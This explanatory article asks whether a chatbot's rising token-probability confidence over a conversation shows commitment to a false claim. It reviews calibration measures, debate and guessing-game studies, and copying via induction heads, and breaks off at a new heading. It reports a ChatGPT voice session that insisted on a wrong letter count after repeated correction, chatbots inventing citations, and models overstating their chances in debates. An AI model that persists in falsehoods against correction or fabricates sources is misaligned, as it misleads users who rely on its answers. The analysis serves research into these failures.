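# Does rising confidence over a conversation show that a chatbot is committed to a false claim?

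## What confidence, fabrication and persistence mean here

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each token, and researchers often treat these probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. When a model repeats a claim over several turns, the probabilities often rise, for false claims as well as true ones. Words already in the conversation are easy to predict, so the probabilities may rise whether or not the model would hold on to a false claim when the user objects.

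### A wrong answer that outlasted its correction

In September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a clip of a conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode. Landymore (2026) described it in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, an article for the news site Futurism. Husk asked how many e's are in the word "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, though there are four. It then spelled the word aloud, with all four e's, and answered three again. Husk objected several times that there were four, and ChatGPT repeated its answer each time. At one point it said "Alright" and fell silent, but when Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it replied, "No, it's still three."

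The system had told Husk that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, this model listens and speaks at the same time and can delegate deeper reasoning to other models. The employee said it did not delegate in the clip, so the clip is evidence about a fast voice model, not the company's strongest one. The clip also provides no evidence about confidence in the technical sense, because it contains no token probabilities and a synthetic voice's firm tone cannot substitute for them.

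A fabricated claim is a specific false statement with no source behind it, such as a citation to a paper that nobody wrote. Every fabrication is a wrong answer, but many wrong answers are ordinary slips. In Husk's case, the system persisted in the answer "three", which was wrong but not fabricated, because it had the letters of "seventeen" to count and miscounted them. Chatbots do not always persist in a fabrication when challenged. In January 2023, Phil Davis described on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, how ChatGPT made up a claim about a nonexistent study by the AAAS, an American scientific society, then admitted the mistake and apologized.

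Persistence means keeping a false claim after a correction, which is a user message that says the answer is wrong. A correction may include an answer string, a specific answer, right or wrong, that the user puts forward. "I think that's wrong" contains no answer string, but Husk's "it's four" does. In its experiments, *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) counts an error as persistent if it survives a request to answer again, which need not contain any objection. That is a much weaker test than a correction, so the two rates should be reported separately. The opposite failure is capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects to it.

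### How earlier replies shape the next token

To write a reply, a model takes in the conversation so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the input at any turn as everything the user has written up to that point and all of the model's earlier replies.

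A false claim that the model wrote at turn 1 is part of its input at turn 2, along with everything the user typed, and nothing in the format marks it as false. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, don't change during an ordinary chat. So if the model assigns a claim a higher probability at turn 3 than at turn 1, the text in between caused the increase.

### Sequence likelihood and entropy

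Any score that researchers compute from these probabilities is a form of token-level confidence. A common one, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is sequence likelihood: the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. For an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ after a conversation $h$, it is

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right) = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

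The result lies between 0 and 1. The formula divides by $n$ because a plain product shrinks with every extra token, which would make long answers look doubtful merely for being long. In their survey of the field, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) caution that this reduces the effect of length but does not remove it.

Suppose a user asks for a source and the model replies with an invented citation. For simplicity, the citation has three tokens (a surname, a year and a journal), with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.18, and the sequence likelihood, which is the cube root of that product, is about 0.56. The model repeats the citation at turns 2 and 3. At turn 3, the tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, so the product is about 0.85 and the sequence likelihood is about 0.95.

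The citation is still invented, but the probabilities now depend on different text. The score of 0.56 measures how predictable the citation is after a request for a source. The score of 0.95 measures how predictable it is after the same request and two copies of the citation. A person who knew nothing about the subject could also guess the third copy from the first two.

Entropy describes the model's whole prediction at a given position, not just the token that it wrote. Over a vocabulary $V$ it is

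$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) \log_2 p(v \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

the form that appears in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of confidence in machine translation. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. If four surnames were in play at turn 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy at that position was about 1.85 bits. If by turn 3 they stand at 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, it has dropped to about 0.62 bits. Low entropy means a concentrated prediction. The prediction can be concentrated on a falsehood, and a random draw can still land on a token outside the concentration.

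Both measures apply to strings of tokens, and different strings can express the same claim. Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have one meaning, so a model can divide its probability among the three without any doubt about the capital of France. The invented citation's modest score of 0.4 at turn 1 may partly reflect the several formats possible, with the surname first or the title first. Once a copy is in the conversation, the format is more or less settled, which raises the score whether or not the source exists.

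### Other signals, and how researchers grade them

Many commercial chatbots return only text, so researchers cannot inspect the token probabilities directly. They can instead ask the model how confident it is, and its answer is called verbalized confidence. A typical instruction, from *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), is "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." The model generates this number as text, and the number may not match the token probabilities of the answer.

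P(True) sits somewhere between the two. The researcher shows the model a question together with the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and computes

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

from the probabilities of the two words at the start of the reply. This scores a verdict on the answer, where sequence likelihood scores the answer's wording.

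A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Tran, for example, trains a probe on first-turn answers and applies it unchanged to later turns. Probing requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Partly for that reason, most experiments on confidence across turns use open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, usually with short factual questions. These conditions differ considerably from those of a commercial voice assistant. Different measures of confidence can also disagree within a single conversation, so a finding about "confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

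Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives a group of answers about 90% confidence but gets only 60% of them right, that group's gap is about 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues measured the sequence likelihood of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Its calibration error was about 6% on first answers. After a message meant to talk the model out of its answer, the error was about 26%, and the model had become more overconfident.

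AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. In most studies the positive cases are correct answers. A model that reported its average accuracy as its confidence on every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For predicting persistence, the relevant positive cases are false claims that the model kept after being corrected.

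### Commitment or context

Commitment here means a disposition to keep a claim against good evidence, beyond what the repeated text alone would produce. It is a pattern of behaviour and implies no feeling, intention or stake in being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, uses the word similarly, for a "behavioural disposition to stand behind its answer". In that study, a model answers a question, later sees its answer again, and either passes it on to a fictitious user or substitutes "I don't know." The disposition can therefore be measured by counting these choices. However, it is weaker than commitment as defined here, because the model receives no counterevidence between the two steps. Tran calls the output of the frozen probe a "persistence readout" and likewise makes no claim about a psychological state.

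On the commitment explanation, the rise in confidence from 0.56 to 0.95 reflects a growing disposition to keep the invented citation. On the context explanation, it is a context effect, meaning a change in confidence that comes from the text already in the conversation, whether or not that text is true. Both explanations trivially involve context, because the model's parameters are fixed and only the text has changed. They differ on whether that text only makes the same words easier to produce or also makes the model less responsive to evidence against them.

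Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then let the model answer again, with or without advice. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the second prompt hid its first answer, and in 13.1% when the first answer was visible. The researchers attribute the difference to a drive to stay consistent with an earlier choice. That may be right, but the model may also have copied the visible answer, and this comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations.

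In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a city from a series of hints. In some runs, they replaced the latest hint with a question asking whether this was a valid hint, followed by the answer yes. Although this exchange contained no information about the city, the P(True) of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 74% to 85%. The result supports the context explanation by showing that confidence, at least as measured by P(True), can rise because a conversation has got longer. In a game of twenty questions, however, the same kind of filler lowered P(True) on average.

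The two explanations predict different responses to a correct correction. Suppose the user replies at turn 4 that the cited paper does not exist, gives good grounds, and names the paper that does support the point. If the earlier rise in confidence reflected commitment, the model should tend to keep its citation anyway. The claims whose confidence rose most should also survive most often, even among conversations that had repeated them equally often. If the rise was only a context effect, the correction adds a rival string to the context, which becomes easy to predict too, and the model should often switch to it, perhaps with high confidence. The quality of the user's grounds should then matter fairly little, so the model would drop a real citation almost as easily as an invented one when told to.

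Persistence alone does not show whether a chatbot is committed to a false claim. If several copies of the claim outweigh a single mention of the right answer, the context explanation also predicts that the model will repeat itself. In the "seventeen" clip, the model had already answered repeated objections with "three" by the last exchange. It would say "three" again whether it had a real disposition to defend its count or was merely continuing the pattern. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that holds the repeated text constant and varies the rest.

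Both explanations could be partly right. Most of a rise could come from repetition, while a smaller remainder predicts which claims persist. The mixture could also differ between models, or between kinds of error, such as a miscounted letter and an invented source. The latitude experiments of Kumaran and colleagues give some reason to expect a mixture. The models that stuck to a visible answer also gave opposing advice more weight, relative to supporting advice, than Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) prescribes, which stubbornness alone would not easily explain.

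## Whether confidence rises as a conversation goes on

Confidence often rises over a conversation, but it can also stay level or fall, depending on how it is measured, the model and what each new turn adds. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found that verbalized confidence rose during debates. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) found that it fell or hardly moved when newer models were asked to elaborate on their own answers. In the guessing games of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, P(True) sometimes rose after a turn that contained no information. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) looked for sudden drops in confidence, measured as jumps in entropy, and treated them as a warning.

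| Study | Model | Signal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Nguyen | Ten models from early 2025 | Verbalized chance of winning a debate | From 72.9% to 83.3% over three rounds |
| Harshavardhan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verbalized confidence | Down 3.2 points over five turns |
| Harshavardhan | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verbalized confidence | Up 0.7 and 0.1 points over five turns |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | P(True), guessing a city | Up 11.75 points after an empty turn |
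| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | P(Sufficient), guessing a city | Down 11.3 points after an empty turn |
| Khalid and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | Entropy averaged over the whole reply | A sharp jump about once in 51 turns and once in 5 |

When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B the same question a second time, one measure of confidence, sequence likelihood, rose by 0.14, while another, verbalized confidence, fell by 0.10.

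### Confidence in winning a debate

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 policy debates between ten models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B. One motion was whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final round. After writing each speech, a model placed a private bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Both sides wrote their openings at the same time, so they placed their first bets before seeing any opposing argument. The average bet was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech.

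Only one side can win a debate, so the average bet across both sides should be 50% at every stage. A single debater may have good reason to go from 70% to 85% if its opponent argues badly, but then the opponent's bet should fall. Instead, both sides finished at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates. This argument doesn't depend on knowing who won. That matters because the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen used often disagreed with one another and could reach different verdicts on the same debate.

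In a further set of debates, each model faced a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally competent. The average bet still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. This last result is weaker than it looks, because about half of the average rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had opened at 36% and 43%. Gemini finished at 54%, so most of its movement was towards the correct figure. o3-mini and QwQ-32B started and finished at about 50%.

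The change in confidence also varied a lot between models in the main debates, from a rise of 20.8 points for Gemma 3 27B to a fall of 1.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model had only about 12 turns as a debater, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain, but the overall rise is clear enough.

The cause of the rise is less clear. A debate speech is a one-sided case for the speaker's own victory, and each model placed its bet right after writing one, before it could read the opponent's speech for that round. The bet may therefore partly reflect the one-sided text the model had just written. Prasad and Nguyen found some support for this when they told models to think explicitly about why the opponent could win as well. The rise shrank to about three points (67.0% to 70.1%). When they instead told each model that its opponent, actually a copy of itself, was highly skilled, the rise was 6.7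 points. Both results are consistent with the one-sided text raising the bets, but also with a simpler explanation, that the models took the instructions as a request for more modest bets.

The debaters argued for assigned positions and bet on whether they would win, so their bets don't measure confidence in a factual claim. A model could become more confident of winning without becoming more likely to repeat a falsehood to a user who had corrected it.

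Confidence can rise even when a model gives up its position. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and reported their confidence during the debate. Models that defended their answers reported no less confidence after criticism, and models that switched to the opponent's answer often reported more than before. The prompts instructed both models to be confident, and neither ever reported less than 60%, so the instructions may largely explain why criticism didn't lower their confidence. But a growing attachment to the original answer cannot explain why confidence rose after a switch.

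Zhang, Li and colleagues found something similar in token probabilities. Among the conversations in which the sequence likelihood of Llama 3.1 8B rose after persuasion, 23.7% had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. The larger calibration error after persuasion does not by itself show that confidence rose, because accuracy fell, which would have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence had not changed.

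### Elaborating on an earlier answer

Most users ask a question and then ask for more detail, rather than staging a debate. Harshavardhan tested something closer to this with three strong commercial models of early 2026. After each model's first answer, Harshavardhan sent four follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", that neither offered new evidence nor disagreed with the model. Harshavardhan had predicted that verbalized confidence would rise, but it fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

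The study used only 15 questions per model in these conversations: five factual, five technical and five open-ended. On the factual questions, the average change in confidence was zero for every model. This is little evidence either way on whether repetition makes a model more confident, because the models' stated confidence was already close to 100% in their first answers and had almost no room to rise. Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points on the open-ended questions and changed by only 0.2 points on the technical ones, so nearly all of its average decline came from the five open-ended questions.

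The study's measurement of confidence also has problems. Its figures come from a follow-up that asked what the model was "most and least confident about", which invites qualifications. The follow-up appeared only once in each conversation, so it is unclear how every turn received its own figure. The results are a reasonable warning against assuming that verbalized confidence always rises, but not a good estimate of how far it falls.

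Harshavardhan's second claim, about calibration, deserves more suspicion. As a control, the study put each question to the model five times, in five separate chats. Gemini's calibration error was 0.327 in the first chat, 0.005 in the second, and near zero in the rest. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement with repeated exposure that a continuous conversation prevents.

But separate chats share no memory, so Gemini could not have learned from the first chat when it answered in the second. The results should therefore differ only by chance. A fall from 0.327 to 0.005 is far too large to be chance, so something other than the model's experience must have changed.

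Gemini's verbalized confidence barely differed between the chats, so the drop in its calibration error must have come from the accuracy scores. Suppose Gemini stated nearly 100% confidence on all 15 questions. If the scoring marked only the five open-ended answers wrong, the calibration error would be about 5/15, or 0.33. If it marked all 15 right, the error would be close to zero. The study's two values are almost exactly these. Open-ended questions have no single correct answer to score against, and Harshavardhan acknowledges that the drop occurred mainly on these questions and that their right-or-wrong scores may be noisy. A change in the scoring of five answers is a much more plausible explanation than learning across chats.

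The scores within conversations look unreliable too. Harshavardhan describes Gemini's calibration error as flat at about 0.333, but the study's figures for the five turns are 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333. The errors for Claude and GPT-5.2 also drop at turns 2 and 4 and jump back at turns 3 and 5. GPT-5.2's error is 0.059 at turn 4 and 0.629 at turn 5, although its confidence hardly changed over the conversation. Three models from different companies are unlikely to have gained and then lost accuracy at the same turns, so the calibration results probably shouldn't carry much weight.

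### A turn that adds no information

A longer conversation usually contains more information, so some rise in confidence may be justified. Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed their placebo experiment to separate the effect of added information from the effect of length. In both guessing games, one model gave hints until another could identify the secret city or object. They kept these conversations fixed and had four open-weight models guess after each hint. In one example, the hints were that the city was in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the answer was Bogor in Indonesia.

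For a given turn, the researchers measured confidence before the latest hint, after it, and after replacing it with a filler exchange about a "valid hint". If a confidence signal tracks evidence, it should change after the real hint but stay roughly the same after the filler.

Besides P(True), verbalized confidence and the agreement between repeated guesses, they tested a signal of their own called P(Sufficient). It works like P(True), except that the question is whether the information so far is enough to establish that the model's guess is the only correct answer. In a game like this, a model might name Bogor by luck after two hints, while hundreds of other cities still fit. P(True) should then be moderate at best, and P(Sufficient) should be very low even though the guess is right.

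These are the average scores on the city game, in percent:

| Model | Signal | Before | After filler | After real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(True) | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | P(True) | 88.2 | 88.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | P(True) | 39.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | P(True) | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(Sufficient) | 44.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | P(Sufficient) | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
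| Qwen2.5 7B | P(Sufficient) | 41.4 | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | P(Sufficient) | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

The filler raised P(True) by 14.61 points for Qwen2.5 72B. It raised P(True) by 11.75 points for Llama 3.1 8B, more than the 9.69 points that the real hint added. Llama named the right city only about 15% of the time over the whole game, so its P(True) was already much too high before the filler.

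The effect varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) did not move, and the small fall for Qwen2.5 7B was not statistically significant. In twenty questions, filler lowered P(True) by 12.93 points for Qwen2.5 7B and shifted it by about two points or less for the other models. Filler never moved verbalized confidence by more than about five points in either game. Across all models, signals and games, confidence changed significantly in 18 of 40 comparisons after filler and in 27 of 40 after real hints. These results are not enough to predict whether filler would raise confidence for a new model or task.

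The example conversations contain the hints but none of the model's earlier guesses, so the rises in P(True) can't come from the model repeating a claim it had already written. Something else in the context must have caused them. The filler's wording may have contributed, since "valid" and "Yes" could work as mild approval.

P(Sufficient) did better in one respect, because filler never raised it significantly on the city game. For Llama 3.1 70B, filler lowered it from 14.27 to 2.97. Zhang, Yang and colleagues take such falls as confirmation that the signal tracks evidence, since it penalizes a useless turn. This seems too generous, because the filler took no evidence away. A signal that tracked only evidence would have stayed at 14.27, as their experimental design also called for. The 11-point fall is still a response to uninformative text, even if too low a score is the more cautious error.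 For Qwen2.5 72B, the real hint lowered P(Sufficient) slightly more than the filler did, so the signal didn't distinguish between them.

Real hints did not raise every signal steadily either. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of turns in a conversation in which confidence rose, minus the share in which it fell. On the city game, P(Sufficient) for Qwen2.5 72B had a tau of 0.84, a nearly steady climb. Verbalized confidence for Llama 3.1 8B had a tau of −0.07, essentially no trend.

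Zhang, Yang and colleagues also condensed all the hints so far into one summary and gave it to the model in a single prompt, without the conversation. Across models and games, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on average. Yet the P(True) of Llama 3.1 8B on the city game was 80.7% in the conversation and 51.6% with the summary. The verbalized confidence of Llama 3.1 70B instead rose, from 80.6% in the conversation to 87.7% with the summary. The same information can evidently produce different confidence depending on how it is presented.

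### When entropy rises instead

Models tend to do worse when a user gives them a task in pieces, for example a maths problem with one condition per message, than when they receive everything at once. Khalid and colleagues built a system called ERGO to address this. ERGO averages the entropy over every token of a reply and compares the result with the previous turn. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold, ERGO has the model rewrite all the user's messages as one prompt. A fresh copy of the model then answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there.

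The ERGO tests covered five models on programming, database queries, function calls, table captions and school mathematics. GPT-4o mini scored 44.3 out of 100 on average when the task arrived in pieces, 71.8 with ERGO and 73.8 when it received the whole task in one prompt. GPT-4o scored 51.4 when the task arrived in pieces, 75.6 with ERGO and 79.2 when it received the whole task at once.

A reset might help regardless of entropy, so Khalid and colleagues also tested random and fixed-interval resets with Llama 3.1 8B. On function calls, entropy-guided resets added 12.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for fixed ones, and used fewer resets than either. This is decent evidence that the timing mattered. The database result is less convincing because entropy-guided resets added 40 points, compared with 26 for fixed ones, but were used more than twice as often. All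 these comparisons used only 50 questions per task.

ERGO's success does not show that entropy generally rises during a conversation. The system responds only to sharp jumps, using a threshold that the researchers set separately for each model. It reset GPT-4o about once every 51 turns and Llama 3.1 8B, which had a much lower threshold, about once every five. Each turn also added information about the task, and a new condition can justifiably make the next reply uncertain. A user who asks for the same citation again adds no such information.

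Still, it may seem odd that rising entropy could be a warning sign in one study while rising confidence is the worry in others. The two can happen together, in the same reply. Suppose that a reply has $n$ tokens, of which $m$ belong to a repeated claim. If $\bar H_{\text{claim}}$ is the average entropy over the claim and $\bar H_{\text{rest}}$ the average over everything else, the average for the whole reply is

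$$\bar H = \frac{m}{n}\,\bar H_{\text{claim}} + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\bar H_{\text{rest}}.$$

The invented citation from the earlier example is three tokens long and appears at turn 1 in a reply of 20 tokens. The citation averages 1.8 bits per token and the other 17 tokens, mostly stock phrasing, average 0.5 bits, so the whole reply averages about 0.70 bits. At turn 3 the user asks how the cited paper applies to a new problem, and the model writes 60 tokens. The citation now averages 0.4 bits, while the other 57 tokens, which deal with the new problem, average 1.2 bits. The reply's average rises to 1.16 bits, even though the citation's entropy has fallen by more than three quarters. A system like ERGO could therefore register a jump in uncertainty when the model is repeating its invented source with near certainty.

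*Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, computes entropy separately for the entire response and for the final answer. Token probabilities vary a good deal within a reply. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates about how to score essays and found that token probabilities passed through four distinct phases over the course of an agent's argument. An average over the whole argument would hide those phases.

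Entropy and probability can even rise together at a single token. Suppose two surnames each have a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. Later the first surname has a probability of 0.55, and the remaining 0.45 is spread evenly over 45 other names. The first surname is now more probable, but the entropy has risen to about 3.5 bits because there are many more alternatives. To find out whether a model has become more confident in an invented citation, researchers need the probabilities of the citation's own tokens at each turn. Neither the entropy of the reply nor the model's stated confidence can replace those measurements.

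## Why repeated text becomes more probable

Copying is the simplest way that context affects a language model's predictions. When the most recent words also appeared earlier in the text, the model raises the probability of whatever followed them there.

### Copying an invented name

Suppose a user asks who first described a rare moss, and the model invents a "Dr Telmarick". The name takes three tokens, "Tel", "mar" and "ick". When the model first writes the name, it has no earlier mention to copy. Thousands of names could follow "Dr", and quite a few could begin with "Tel", so each token has a low probability.

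By the second mention, the chat contains one earlier "Dr", and "Tel" came after it, so "Tel" becomes more probable. After "Tel", the rest is easier still. "Dr" might introduce somebody else, but the only "Tel" in the chat led to "mar", and "mar" led to "ick". At the third mention there are two earlier copies, and they agree. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the three mentions might look like this:

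| Mention | "Tel" | "mar" | "ick" | Sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Much of this copying happens in attention heads, components that weight each earlier position in the text and carry information forward from the positions with high weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied one type, induction heads, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

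*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this as a two-step process. First, a head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "mar" records that "Tel" preceded it. When the text ends in "Tel" again, an induction head in a higher layer gives a high weight to the position with the matching record and makes the token there, "mar", more probable as the next token. The model learns this procedure during ordinary training. A head's weights add up to one, so two matching positions can together take a larger share than one could, which is one reason a third mention can be more probable than a second.

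Researchers test for induction heads with a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict the second half only by copying the first. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using sequences of 128 tokens. These models copied less accurately as the distance between the two halves grew.

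### The self-reinforcement effect

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how much probability a sentence gains from repetition. They trained a model of 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and fed the model each one 100 times in a row. For a sentence with $n$ earlier copies in the text, they computed the average token probability

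$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \frac{1}{L_s}\sum_{l=1}^{L_s} p(x_{n,l} \mid s^0, \dots, s^{n-1}, x_{n,1}, \dots, x_{n,l-1}),$$

where $D$ is the set of sentences, $L_s$ is the number of tokens in sentence $s$, $s^0, \dots, s^{n-1}$ are the earlier copies, and $x_{n,l}$ is the $l$-th token of the current one. Unlike sequence likelihood, this is an ordinary average, but the two are usually close. For the first appearance of the invented citation, they are 0.60 and 0.56.

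A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose with almost every further copy, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, and weaker for random tokens than for real sentences. A model's replies tend to be text that it gives a high probability, so they are good candidates for reinforcement.

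The researchers supplied all the copies in this experiment, so the effect doesn't require the model to have made the claim itself. They also saw the same rise when the model got stuck in a loop of its own, repeating a sentence about the location of a lunar crater.

Whether a model gets stuck repeating itself also depends on how it picks tokens. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, studied text that GPT2-XL (about 1.7 billion parameters) generated normally. When the model always picked the most probable token, 37.8% of the four-token sequences were repeats that had become more probable since their previous appearance. When it drew at random from the more probable tokens, the figure was 1.7%. These percentages reflect both how often the model repeated itself and how often repeats became more probable, so they don't measure the strength of the effect alone. Zhu and colleagues called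 the effect's existence in larger models a conjecture.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (October 2023), Yan, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on two families of open-weight models, OPT and LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", LLaMA-7B's probability for "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions substantially increased the probability of the repeated sentences in every model they tested.

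The researchers also replaced all but a few tokens in each copy with random ones. Even one shared token was enough to start the effect. When two adjacent tokens stayed the same, their average probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated the pair, it rose to about 0.2, however far apart they were. Larger models showed stronger effects. When the researchers prevented each token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the one just before it, the reinforcement of adjacent tokens fell by a factor of ten. This would be expected if induction heads were responsible, because their first step records the preceding token.

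Yan and colleagues also revised the earlier finding about random tokens. In their larger models, the probability of even random strings approached one. They suggest that model size and the amount of training data explain the difference, which seems likely. The smaller gain for random strings was probably a limitation of the 2022 model rather than a general rule.

One proposed explanation for why repeated text becomes more probable is that copying helps a model predict ordinary text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. Training rewards accurate prediction, so a model that uses this pattern does better.

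### Chat models copy less, but still copy

These experiments used base models, which are trained only to continue text. Chat models are also trained to follow instructions, which seems to weaken the effect. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, compared seven base models with eight instruction-tuned ones, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models completed sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___", where "rash" was the target but many other words would fit. Each word was the target in four different sentences, separated by one, three or seven unrelated sentences, and the completed sentences remained in the context.

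By the fourth sentence, the log-probability of the target had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in the base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in the instruction-tuned models. Assuming natural logarithms, the target became 8 to 62 times as probable in the base models and about 2 to 6 times in the instruction-tuned ones. The number of sentences in between did not affect the gain in the base models. In all eight instruction-tuned models, the gain shrank as that number increased, though in two the decrease was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

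So instruction tuning reduced the effect without removing it. The task may also understate the effect in a chat, because the target returned in a new sentence each time, whereas a chatbot that repeats a citation often repeats the words around it too. Each unrelated sentence also put another word after the same "Answer:" cue, which gave the model more words to copy. These competing words could explain part of the decline with distance, but probably not all of it, since the base models were given the same words and showed no decline.

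Ren and Wang also had the models classify words as living or nonliving, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct label exceeded that of the wrong one. Repetition increased this margin in every base model and most instruction-tuned models, but reduced it in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. When the researchers disabled ten attention heads linked to the effect, the gain from repetition fell from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of Llama 3 8B, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the instruction-tuned version. They conclude that the instruction-tuned model depends much less on attention to earlier occurrences.

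That conclusion may be too strong. The heads were chosen by how well their attention to earlier occurrences predicted the gain from repetition. In instruction-tuned models, the correlation between attention and gain was always below 0.12, so this method could easily have missed the heads that mattered.

Other recent studies are consistent with an effect that is weaker after instruction tuning but still present. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured how often Llama and Gemma models reused grammatical constructions from the previous turn of a dialogue, compared with constructions from an unrelated one. Base and instruction-tuned models both favoured the previous turn, but the advantage was about a quarter smaller, in log-odds, after instruction tuning. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), Wan, Cao and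 colleagues examined attention during games and web tasks, in work that included Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The tenth token of a reply, for example, put extra attention on tokens near the tenth position of earlier replies. Copying would be expected to produce this pattern, but attention weights alone don't show how much the copied token's probability rises.

Experimental evidence also comes from voice models that, like the one in the "seventeen" clip, listen and speak at the same time. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations that hadn't contained it. The more often they inserted it, the more often two speech models said it over the next 20 seconds. Because the researchers added the word, the topic of the conversation can't explain the repetition. Repeating a stray word is still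 very different from defending a wrong answer.

### The effect does not depend on truth

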